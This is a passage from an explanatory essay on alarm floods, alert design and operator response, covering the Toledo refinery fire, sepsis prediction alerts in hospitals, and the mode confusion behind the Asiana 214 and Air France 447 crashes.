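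Operators need alarms most during an upset, but the average alarm rate on ordinary days is a poor guide to conditions during one, as a more recent accident shows. On 20 September 2022, naphtha, a flammable liquid, overflowed from a tower at a BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, into a drum meant for fuel gas. Two employees drained the drum onto the ground. The vapour caught fire and killed them both.

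In *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board reports that in about 12 hours, 3,712 alarms reached a console that normally had a single operator. The worst ten minutes had 281 alarms, a slightly higher rate than the one usually quoted for Milford Haven. The Toledo refinery also lacked a display comparing flows in and out, which could have revealed the overflow.

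The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. It had high priority and its own colour, and the refinery counted on the operator's response as one of its safeguards. But 55 alarms reached the console over the next seven minutes, and an operator did not radio the staff outside until 6:17. The designers had made the operator responsible for responding to the alarm, but the rest of the alarm system made that very hard. One operator told the investigators that he remembered "feeling very overwhelmed" as the alarms came in.

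Yet in most months of 2022, the same console met the ISA-18.2 targets. In January, fewer than 0.2% of ten-minute periods had more than ten alarms. The standard measures time in flood over at least 30 days, and its 1% limit equals 7.2 hours in a 30-day month. A plant could therefore have a seven-hour flood on a single shift every month and still meet the target.

CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods, covering their number, length, size and peak rate. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) records that ISA intended to do so and had given a timetable, but the recommendation was still open that May. In EEMUA 191's existing guidance, as CSB quotes it, 20 to 100 alarms in the ten minutes after an upset are "hard to cope with", and with more than 100 the operator will very probably stop using the system. The Toledo refinery has since adopted this guidance. CSB's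 *Status Change Summary* for the Toledo recommendation reports that the refinery now measures floods daily as well as monthly, and that staff review every time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

### Whether hiding alarms helps

Engineers can also reduce a flood without deleting any alarms. Deadbands and short delays prevent repeats. Grouping replaces several related alarms with one. Suppression hides an active alarm when it is irrelevant, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is switched off. Operators can also shelve an alarm, which hides it for a limited time.

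The evidence that these methods work is limited. In a student dissertation, Hills projected that targeted suppression would cut alarm rates by about 30%. The CSB made an informed but untested judgment that fuller use of deadbands and delays at Toledo would have made the flood of alarms more manageable, and that the operators could then have prevented or stopped the flow of naphtha into the drum.

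Judging by CSB's counts, preventing repeated alarms would probably have reduced the flood considerably but not ended it. In the 75 minutes before the fire, 203 different alarms sounded 765 times, and six of them accounted for nearly half of those soundings. If those six had sounded only once each, about 410 soundings would have remained, or 55 every ten minutes. Even if all 203 alarms had sounded only once, the operators would have faced 27 every ten minutes, more than twice the flood threshold.

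To get below the threshold, the refinery would also have needed to group or suppress alarms, or to stop the upset that was causing them. CSB argues that shutting the unit down, or circulating its contents without processing them, would probably have let the operators cope. It recommended that the refinery give employees clear authority to stop unsafe work and train them to use it, especially during alarm floods. HSE's criticism of the attempts to keep the Milford Haven unit running supports the same conclusion.

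The main objection to suppression is that it can hide the one alarm that matters. Events at Toledo partly support this objection. As the tower filled with naphtha that evening, an operator shelved its two high-level alarms, which removed them from the list of active alarms. The tower then overflowed into the drum. The most frequent alarm of the last 75 minutes, which sounded 22 times in one minute, indicated a high flow from that part of the plant into the drum. This alarm was a clue to where the liquid was coming from, and a crude rule that silenced the most frequent alarms would have removed it.

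One argument for suppressing alarms is that a flood of them also hides alarms. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on the high-flow alarm, although it was displayed. The valve that fed naphtha to the tower stayed open until nearly 20 minutes after the fire began. A deadband or a delay might have turned the 22 signals into one steady alarm, which would have been easier to notice.

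The guidance also restricts which alarms a plant may hide. The refinery's policy of June 2023 allows automatic suppression only for groups of alarms that engineers have chosen in advance, only after a defined event, and only when hiding them cannot create a hazard. Limits on shelving can be loose. At the time of the accident, operators could shelve some alarms for up to 12 hours, about as long as the alarm flood lasted. The Norwegian *Principles for alarm systems design* also requires plants to define every important safety-related alarm as a "key alarm" and to present it so that operators can still see and use it during an overload.

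These restrictions answer much of the objection because they keep the most dangerous conditions in view while reducing less important alarms. They work less well in an upset that the engineers did not foresee. Automatic suppression also relies on the plant's instruments to determine the equipment's state. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a shut valve as open, and a suppression rule using that reading could have hidden the wrong alarms.

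## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

A sepsis alert reports a prediction, whereas a refinery alarm usually reports an instrument reading, such as the level in a tank. In the hospitals described below, most of the sepsis alerts were wrong.

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About 1.7 million Americans develop it each year and up to 270,000 die, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*. Prompt antibiotics save lives, but early sepsis can look like many other illnesses, so hospitals use software to search electronic health records for signs of it. One of the most widely used is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health records company Epic Systems. It calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, and an alert appears when the score passes the hospital's threshold.

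### Whom the alert interrupts

A sepsis alert usually reaches a nurse or doctor who is busy with other patients. They then have to reassess the patient, which may mean going to the bedside, ordering blood tests and starting antibiotics. Hospitals differ in who receives the alert. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* describes a Mayo Clinic intensive care unit in Florida where a yellow triangle appeared in the patient's record and a pager message went to a nursing team leader, who decided whether to call the rapid response team. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* is the protocol for a Saudi trial in which the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team. The bedside nurse and a doctor both had to acknowledge it.

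An interruptive alert blocks the screen until the clinician responds. A passive alert, such as an icon beside a patient's name, lets the clinician keep working. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* uses "passive" more narrowly, for messages that a clinician has to scroll to find. The hospital in that paper chose a third design, a coloured message at the side of the screen that is easy to see but blocks nothing, partly because a pop-up might appear while the anaesthetist was dealing with an emergency.

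A pop-up is sure to appear on the screen someone is using, though they may close it unread. It also takes up their time whether or not it is right, so by LookOut's rule it needs to be more likely to be right than an icon does. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at an American community hospital that had replaced a sepsis pop-up. One doctor called the old pop-up "irritating" because it prompted them to reorder a lactate test every time they opened the patient's chart, even if they had already recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

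### Why most alerts are false

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. According to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 2,552 of those stays (7%) involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of them (67%), even though it produced alerts for 18% of all stays.

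Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was therefore 33%. A nurse looking at an alert needs a different number, the probability that this patient has sepsis. This is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. For 1,000 stays, the Michigan percentages give:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 157 | 180 |
| No alert | 47 | 773 | 820 |
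| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 180 alerts are correct, or about 13%. (The study's own counts give 12%, because the table uses rounded percentages.) The false alerts outnumber the correct ones mainly because so few patients have sepsis. The model gives a false alert for only 17% of the patients without it, but there are 930 of those and only 70 with it. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + false-alert rate × (1 − base rate)]

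where the base rate is the share of patients who have the condition. On a ward where 20% of patients had sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and false-alert rate would be right in about 33% of its alerts. Where 2% had it, it would be right in about 4%.

Of the 820 patients without an alert, 47 have sepsis, or 5.7%, which is only slightly below the 7% among all patients. A doctor therefore learns almost nothing from the absence of an alert. Becoming less vigilant because of it would be the error of omission that automation bias produces, and it would be hard to excuse.

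Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little use to a hospital or its patients. The first version of the tool also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection. An alert would then tell that doctor nothing new.

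### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients' records. Andrew Wong, who led the Michigan study, also led the first large independent test of this version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted the model beforehand.

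For each system, the researchers set the threshold so that the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of its alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The new model also ranked patients by risk more accurately. It gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 82% to 92% of the time, up from 65% to 84%.

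MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best ranking score, 92%, but only 20% of its alerts were correct. Oregon Health & Science University scored 85% on ranking, and 26% of its alerts were correct. MetroHealth's alerts were less reliable because sepsis was rarer there, occurring in 1.8% of the visits analyzed, compared with 6.4% at Oregon. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct.

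These percentages count only the first alert of each visit. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and a patient can stay above the threshold for hours. With repeat alerts included, staff would have to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours. Hiding repeats for eight hours after each alert reduces the number considerably, but it doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

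The model's median correct alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. But the model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers had to leave out patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

The definition of sepsis may also make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers counted a patient as a case only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs had worsened. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated is therefore not counted as a miss. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help the patient meet the definition, and the alert is then counted as correct. Wong and colleagues reply that the share of patients with sepsis stayed the same after hospitals switched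 to the new model. This is somewhat reassuring, but the same hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model.

As of August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

### TREWS and the clinician's answer

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which replaced the pop-up that irritated Henry's interviewees. TREWS puts an icon in the clinician's patient list. Clicking it opens a page that shows the patient's measurements and stars the most influential ones. There the doctor can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until there is more information. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made the software wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting. They accepted some loss of warning time so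 that whoever went to the bedside would find something they could check.

Henry and colleagues report that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts over two years, including 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They say that with most other systems, users respond to 6% to 45% of alerts, or the hospital needs dedicated staff to respond. TREWS flagged 82% of the sepsis cases, but only about a quarter of the patients it flagged had sepsis by the researchers' own later criteria, so a high response rate doesn't require most alerts to be right. Suchi Saria, the study's senior author, founded a company with a licence to the technology, and she and Johns Hopkins stand to earn money from it.

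Adams and colleagues (2022) studied deaths among TREWS patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that the main analysis included 6,877 patients with sepsis who had not yet received antibiotics when the alert appeared. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody evaluated it in that time.

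The difference may have nothing to do with the alert. Suppose that 1,000 patients with sepsis arrive on calm shifts and 1,000 on busy ones, and that answering an alert quickly has no effect on survival. On calm shifts, staff answer 80% of alerts quickly and 10% of patients die. On busy shifts, they answer 40% quickly and 16% die, because all care is slower.

| Invented example | Calm shifts | Busy shifts | All | Mortality |
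|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | 80 deaths among 800 | 64 among 400 | 144 among 1,200 | 12.0% |
| Slow or no answer | 20 deaths among 200 | 96 among 600 | 116 among 800 | 14.5% |

Mortality is 17% lower among patients whose alerts were answered quickly, although the quick answers saved nobody. The researchers adjusted for as many differences between patients as they could, but no hospital record fully captures how overstretched a team was that evening. If staff respond fastest to the patients who look worst, quick answers will instead seem less useful than they are. Because every patient in the comparison had an alert, the comparison cannot show what would have happened without TREWS.

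### What the trials found

A randomised trial deals with this problem by choosing at random who gets the alert. The Saudi SCREEN trial covered 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five hospitals, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). The software first ran on every ward with its alerts hidden. Every two months, the alerts became visible on five more wards, chosen at random. The rule was far simpler than Epic's model. An alert appeared if a patient met two of three criteria: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were visible, a statistically significant difference. Possible harms included more kidney replacement therapy and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics.

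In the SCREEN trial, hospitals trained staff to respond to the alerts and expected nurses and doctors to acknowledge and document them, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the alert from the effect of giving both a nurse and a doctor a duty to answer it.

Other research suggests that what happens after an alert matters a good deal. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing-related research, describes a randomised trial in which two machine-learning models triggered a visible alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. The share of patients who received the main treatment was 39.0% in one group and 38.9% in the other. The review also describes a study of an alert for general deterioration that required a nurse and a doctor to meet and discuss the patient.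 Patients who scored just high enough to trigger the meeting needed escalation 10.4 percentage points less often than those who scored just below the threshold. This comparison is more convincing than one between fast and slow responders because patients just above and just below the threshold are very similar.

The systematic review on internal medicine includes a trial of 598 emergency patients in which the alert also notified a pharmacist automatically. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median time patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days rose from 22.5 to 24.1 days. In a Thai trial from the same review, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes.

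*From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency-department studies in which mortality was 19% lower with sepsis alerts. Pooled results like this deserve caution if they include before-and-after comparisons. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined records of 718,000 patients in three English hospital groups. The odds of death fell by 5% to 12% in each group after it introduced a screening tool, but once the researchers allowed for trends that had begun earlier, the fall was significant in only two groups.

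Evidence now suggests that sepsis alerts can save lives in hospitals that organise a response to them. It doesn't show that a more accurate model is enough on its own. SCREEN obtained its result with a rule that a nurse could apply by hand.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue means that people respond less to alarms because most of them need no action. Most hospital data on it come from warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. The hospital doctors in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found sepsis pop-ups accurate or informative.

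A doctor who overrides an alert may have read it and disagreed, rather than dismissed it out of fatigue. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* provides figures that help distinguish the two, for an alert warning prescribers that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. From 2020 to 2024, prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, but only 4% of the rest. Given this difference, they were evidently thinking about the patient rather than closing the window out of habit, whether or not their reasoning was medically sound. The override rate also stayed between 34% and 40% over the years, so they did not tire of the alert.

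Some evidence also points to alert fatigue. In the same data, the alerts that prescribers overrode had appeared 2.23 times on average, compared with 2.01 for those they accepted. The review of shared decision support cites research showing that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a visit produced more of them. At the TREWS hospitals, clinicians were less likely to answer an alert promptly if their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours, but those who had recently answered one themselves were 22% more likely to answer the next. These are all correlations, and a patient who sets off many alerts probably also leaves staff less time to read them.

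Alert fatigue causes harm when people start to override correct alerts along with false ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become automatic. A nurse who ignored every alert from Epic's first model would have been right about seven times out of eight, which is the kind of experience that forms this habit.

One remedy is to reserve the most disruptive alerts for the greatest dangers. In 2009, Paterno and colleagues reported that clinicians complied more often with drug-interaction alerts where the hospital sorted them by severity. The more recent *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital that used three tiers.

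| Tier | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The mandatory tier made up less than 3% of the alerts, within the 5% that the refinery guidance recommends for high-priority alarms. Its success is weak evidence about how much attention prescribers paid, because it was meant to leave them hardly any choice. The bottom row, where over 50,000 reminders changed about 500 prescriptions, is better evidence. A refinery's rationalisation team would probably have moved most of those reminders to a log. Sepsis alerts are harder to sort in this way, since a mandatory tier would force doctors to treat patients based on a prediction that is usually wrong.

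### What a dismissal records, and who owns an unanswered alert

A dismissed TREWS alert records that a particular clinician did not believe at the time that the patient had sepsis. It doesn't record what they saw at the bedside, which may have been the deciding evidence. The system "can't help you with what it can't see," an emergency doctor told Henry and colleagues.

The record of a dismissed alert can look damning if the patient turns out to have sepsis. The TREWS researchers examined 2,463 patients with sepsis who later received a substantial course of antibiotics and whose alerts clinicians had answered within three hours. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of those alerts, or 29%. Some dismissals were mistakes, but clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert when the patient lacked the key symptoms, which may have appeared only afterwards. A reviewer who knows the outcome can easily forget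 that three-quarters of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

About 3,350 TREWS alerts went unanswered, and the record for each contains no name. Several people can see an icon in a patient list, and each may assume that someone else will deal with it. The Mayo unit avoided this by paging one team leader, and SCREEN by requiring two acknowledgements. Assigning an alert to a particular person works only if the software picks the right one. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a newly admitted patient's medicines that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record. That doctor has to close the window to continue, and the hospital's log then shows an override by someone who was never responsible for the task.

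There is little direct evidence on how recording an answer changes what clinicians do. The clinicians Henry interviewed regarded the diagnosis as their own responsibility and said an alert might make them think again but would not sway them. But several worried that regulators would use such systems to standardise care even where a clinician disagreed, and that patients would get treatment they did not need. A doctor with that worry has a reason to confirm an alert when in doubt, because a missed case of sepsis will be traced to the dismissal recorded under their name, while an unnecessary course of antibiotics probably won't have consequences for them.

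The TREWS figures are consistent with this, since about half of the patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed did not meet the researchers' criteria for sepsis. But the criteria may have missed real cases, or clinicians may have been sensibly cautious about a disease in which delay can kill. Workload may instead lead clinicians to dismiss alerts. They dismissed more alerts for patients with sepsis on evening and night shifts, and the researchers suggest that dismissing may have seemed quicker than completing the evaluation and its paperwork. To separate these effects, a hospital would have to compare two alerts that were identical except that only one recorded the clinician's answer, and none of these studies did so.

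## Two airliner accidents: Asiana 214 and Air France 447

Airline pilots have to respond to alerts, as refinery and hospital staff do, but they also have to keep track of which parts of the flying the automation is doing, which can change several times in a few minutes. The crew of Asiana Airlines 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013, thought the automation was still controlling their speed after it had stopped. On Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot disconnected without warning, and the two copilots left to fly by hand did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled.

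### The flight mode annunciator

Three systems do most of the automatic flying in an airliner. The autopilot moves the control surfaces. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets the engine power. The flight director displays a pair of bars that show how to pitch and bank to follow the chosen path, so a pilot flying by hand can steer by them. Each system has several modes. The flight mode annunciator, a strip on each pilot's main display, lists the active modes as abbreviations.

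On a Boeing 777, the strip has separate fields for engine power, direction and vertical path. About four minutes before Asiana 214 crashed, these fields showed SPD, LOC and V/S. SPD meant the autothrottle was holding the selected speed, LOC meant the aircraft was following a radio beam aligned with the runway, and V/S meant it was descending at a fixed vertical speed.

Speed depends on both engine power and pitch. In V/S mode, the autopilot uses pitch to keep the descent rate constant, so the autothrottle holds the speed by changing the power. In flight level change mode, shown as FLCH SPD, the pilot selects an altitude, the autothrottle sets high power for a climb or low power for a descent, and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. When the thrust levers reach idle, the autothrottle changes to HOLD and stops moving them, so that the pilot can adjust them by hand.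 This is safe as long as the autopilot is still holding the speed.

### How Asiana 214 lost its automatic speed control

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident and published its report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*, in 2014. Albright, who writes case studies of accidents for pilots, reproduces the report's timeline.

The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, with only 43 hours in it according to ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash*. Beside him, an instructor on his first flight in that role was the pilot monitoring, whose job is to watch the instruments and set the flaps. A relief first officer observed from a third seat. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the pilot flying had to judge the descent largely by eye, which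 he had never done in a real 777.

Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. At about 1,500 feet, the pilot flying selected flight level change, apparently to descend faster. But less than a minute earlier he had set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the automation started a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle in HOLD.

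| Time | What happened | Autothrottle mode displayed | What was left to control the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:23:57 | The crew selected a fixed rate of descent | SPD | Autothrottle |
| 11:26:26 | The pilot flying selected flight level change | THR (thrust) | Autopilot, by pitch |
| 11:26:29 | He disconnected the autopilot | THR | Pilot |
| 11:26:33 | The thrust levers reached idle | HOLD | Pilot |
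| 11:26:38 | The crew selected 137 knots for landing | HOLD | Pilot |
| 11:26:43 | The pilot flying's flight director went off; the other stayed on | HOLD | Pilot |
| 11:27:45 | The pilot monitoring had pushed the levers forward | THR | Pilot |

The pilot flying thought the autothrottle would resume control of the speed after he moved the levers. For about 70 seconds, the strip showed HOLD and the engines stayed near idle. At 11:27:23, the speed fell below the 132 knots required for landing, and eight seconds later it reached 122 knots. A low-speed alert sounded at 114 knots, when the aircraft was 124 feet up. The pilot monitoring said "speed" about three seconds later and applied full power, but the aircraft was too low and slow to climb away. Its tail struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

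### Why nobody noticed

None of the three pilots recalled seeing the autothrottle mode change to HOLD. The word itself would not have alarmed them, because the strip had also shown HOLD and FLCH SPD less than five minutes earlier, when the flight was proceeding normally because the autopilot was holding the speed. When the two modes appeared again, the autopilot was off. To see the danger, a pilot had to check the modes and the autopilot's status together and remember how they affect each other.

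Two NTSB investigators noted in a talk that the display marks a new mode for ten seconds (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*). In the ten seconds after HOLD appeared, the crew discussed the flight director and the target speed, selected 137 knots and switched off one of the flight directors. Selecting a speed probably made matters worse, because the control panel accepted the number just as it would have if the autothrottle had been controlling the speed.

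Even the airspeed display briefly supported the crew's mistaken belief. As the aircraft passed 500 feet, where Asiana's procedures required a stable approach, its airspeed was 137 knots, exactly the correct speed, but still falling. The idle engines and a descent rate of 1,200 feet per minute, instead of about 700, showed that the approach was not stable, and the NTSB concluded that the crew should have abandoned it.

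Asiana also required pilots to call out mode selections, which might have revealed the mistake, but the pilot flying did not announce that he had selected flight level change. *Asiana 214*, from the aviation news publisher AIN, suggests that the pilot monitoring missed the change because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow enough to set the flaps. William Bramble, one of the investigators, said the training flight had also blurred the two roles. The instructor started more actions than a pilot monitoring normally would, and the trainee was unusually deferential.

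According to Bramble, the pilot monitoring took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. They were busy, tired and confident that the autothrottle was controlling the speed. The pilot flying had also lost a physical cue, the increase in force needed on the control column as the aircraft slowed. He had not trimmed the aircraft to relieve that force, so he was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds (7 to 9 kg), and a few more pounds were easy to miss.

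### What the NTSB found wrong with the design

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists the crew's mistakes as the probable cause: they mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, didn't monitor speed adequately and abandoned the landing too late. It names the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, because Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described these systems inadequately.

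The flight director switches illustrate this complexity. With the autopilot off, turning off both flight directors would have returned the autothrottle to SPD mode, and it would have held 137 knots. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both off and then turning the one for the pilot monitoring back on, but on this flight the two were never off at the same time. The NTSB slide set *Operational Factors* notes that Boeing's operating and training manuals for the 777 did not mention this way of resetting the autothrottle.

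The autothrottle also had a "wake-up" function that could switch it on and add power if it was inactive and the speed fell too low. Asiana had demonstrated this in a simulator to the pilot flying, and Informa Markets reports that it had "astonished" him. But the function did not work in HOLD, so the autothrottle could protect the aircraft after a pilot had disconnected it but not while it was still connected and in HOLD.

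According to FlightGlobal, a test pilot for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told investigators that he did not understand the Boeing 787's equivalent of this exception either. The head of training at a large 777 operator doubted that the exception was widely known. This is good evidence that the crew's misunderstanding was more than a personal lapse. However, a ground instructor at Asiana said he had warned a class that included the pilot flying about the exception. If he did, the pilot either forgot the warning or did not recognise the situation when it arose.

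### How well pilots keep track of modes

Bramble cited a 2012 survey in which 60% of pilots said it took about three months of flying passengers before they felt comfortable with their understanding of the automation. They estimated that 42% of what they knew about it came from such flights, not from the classroom. A pilot with 43 hours on a new type would still be early in that process.

Researchers had described the same problem before the accident. In 1994, Nadine Sarter and David Woods published an experiment in which 20 airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737. The pilots generally handled routine tasks well, but when something unusual happened under time pressure, many lost track of the modes or misunderstood what the automation would do.

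In a 2007 eye-tracking study by Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. They watched speed, altitude and other basic readings far more than the mode annunciations. They frequently failed to check a mode they had just selected or to notice one that had changed automatically. Some looked at the annunciation without working out how the mode would affect the aircraft's behavior.

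The last result matters for designers because a brighter annunciation would help only a pilot who failed to look at it. A pilot who reads HOLD and thinks it means "holding the speed" needs a different word or a different system. The researchers deliberately filled their scenarios with difficult events, so their results do not show how often pilots lose track of modes on ordinary flights.

### Air France 447

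On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with the autopilot and autothrust on. The captain had gone to rest eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The account of what followed comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation authority.

An aircraft measures its airspeed partly through Pitot probes, tubes that face into the oncoming air. The A330 has three independent sets of speed measurements. On Air France 447, the measured speeds became wrong and inconsistent, probably because ice crystals blocked the probes. A blocked probe also affects the altitude and wind readings. In BEA's example, an A330 flying at 272 knots shows a speed of 97 knots and an altitude about 300 feet too low, and the calculated wind changes from a 30-knot headwind to a 249-knot tailwind.

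The flight computers compare the three speeds and reject one that differs too much from the others. If the remaining two disagree, the computers reject both. On Air France 447, the loss of reliable speeds disconnected the autopilot and the autothrust. It also changed the control law, the set of rules that turns movements of the pilot's sidestick into movements of the control surfaces.

In the A330's normal law, the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. A stall occurs when the angle at which the wings meet the air (the angle of attack) is too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. On this flight, alternate law replaced normal law. This removed the stall protection and left the pilots with only a stall warning. The copilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, with unreliable speed displays, in an aircraft that now responded differently.

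The first messages on the pilots' screen listed the functions that had stopped working, but not the disagreement between the speed readings that had caused the failures. The autopilot disconnection had its own alarm, and the loss of autothrust added a chime every five seconds until someone took manual control of the thrust.

Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the copilot who was not flying said, "we've lost the speeds." He had identified the symptom correctly, but neither copilot connected it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots fly by known settings of pitch and power. The pilot flying had already pulled the nose up, raising it from about 2.5 degrees in cruise to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The false drop in displayed altitude might have prompted a small upward correction, but not one this large.

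The aircraft climbed and slowed. The other copilot asked several times for a descent, and the pilot flying lowered the nose for a while. Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, a continuous stall warning began. The pilot flying responded with more power and nose-up inputs. The left speed display had recovered about 15 seconds before the warning began, and all three displays agreed about 15 seconds after. The original fault had therefore lasted about a minute at most, but the aircraft was now near 38,000 feet and stalling. It hit the sea about three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

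### A warning that stopped during the stall

The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds. It stopped around the time the captain returned, when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

The stall warning relies on sensors that measure the angle of attack, which need enough airflow to work. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the system treats the angles as invalid and turns off the warning, mainly to prevent false alarms. On this flight, the angle of attack was so extreme that the measured speeds became invalid, which silenced the warning while the stall was at its worst.

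To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose so that the wings meet the air at a smaller angle. Shortly after the stall warning stopped, the pilot flying made nose-down inputs. The angle of attack decreased, the speed measurements became valid again and the warning returned. Because the warning could stay silent while the nose was held up and return when it was lowered, a pilot who did not know about the 60-knot rule could easily conclude that lowering the nose had caused the stall.

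The rule is a form of automatic suppression and has the same weakness as suppression in a refinery, because the measurement it relies on may be wrong in the emergency the alarm is meant for. An aircraft moving below 60 knots on the ground cannot stall, but a speed that low in the air means that something has gone badly wrong.

The stall warning had already sounded for almost a minute without an effective response before it went silent, so the silence cannot explain how the stall began. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never mentioned the warning. They may not have believed it. BEA says that pilots learn to see flying too fast as a serious danger, and a crew without reliable speeds could have mistaken the shaking of a stalling aircraft for a sign that it was flying too fast.

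### The flight director bars that came back

When the speed readings disagreed, the flight director bars disappeared, but the flight directors remained switched on. The bars return automatically if the system receives consistent data again for about a second, whereas the crew has to press a button to re-engage the autopilot and the autothrust. Airbus's design therefore required the crew to act before the aircraft resumed flying itself, but not before it resumed giving the pilot directions.

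The bars can also give different guidance when they return. Before the fault, they would have guided a pilot back to the cruising altitude. BEA explains that they reappear in vertical speed mode, which normally takes the current rate of climb or descent as its target. If the aircraft is climbing when they return, they can therefore direct the pilot to keep climbing. The annunciator shows the new mode, but a pilot struggling to control the aircraft is unlikely to read it.

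AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) presents the pitch-up commands shown by the flight director bars as a likely reason for the pilot's nose-up inputs. This is plausible, but the flight recorder did not store what the bars showed, so investigators had to reconstruct it, and nobody can know whether the pilot was looking at them. The bars also cannot explain his first nose-up input, which he made as they disappeared.

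Airbus's procedures told crews to turn the flight directors off if they did not intend to follow them, but this crew left them on. The instruction is sensible, though it requires pilots to remember to switch off something that is no longer shown on the display.

### Two opposite failures

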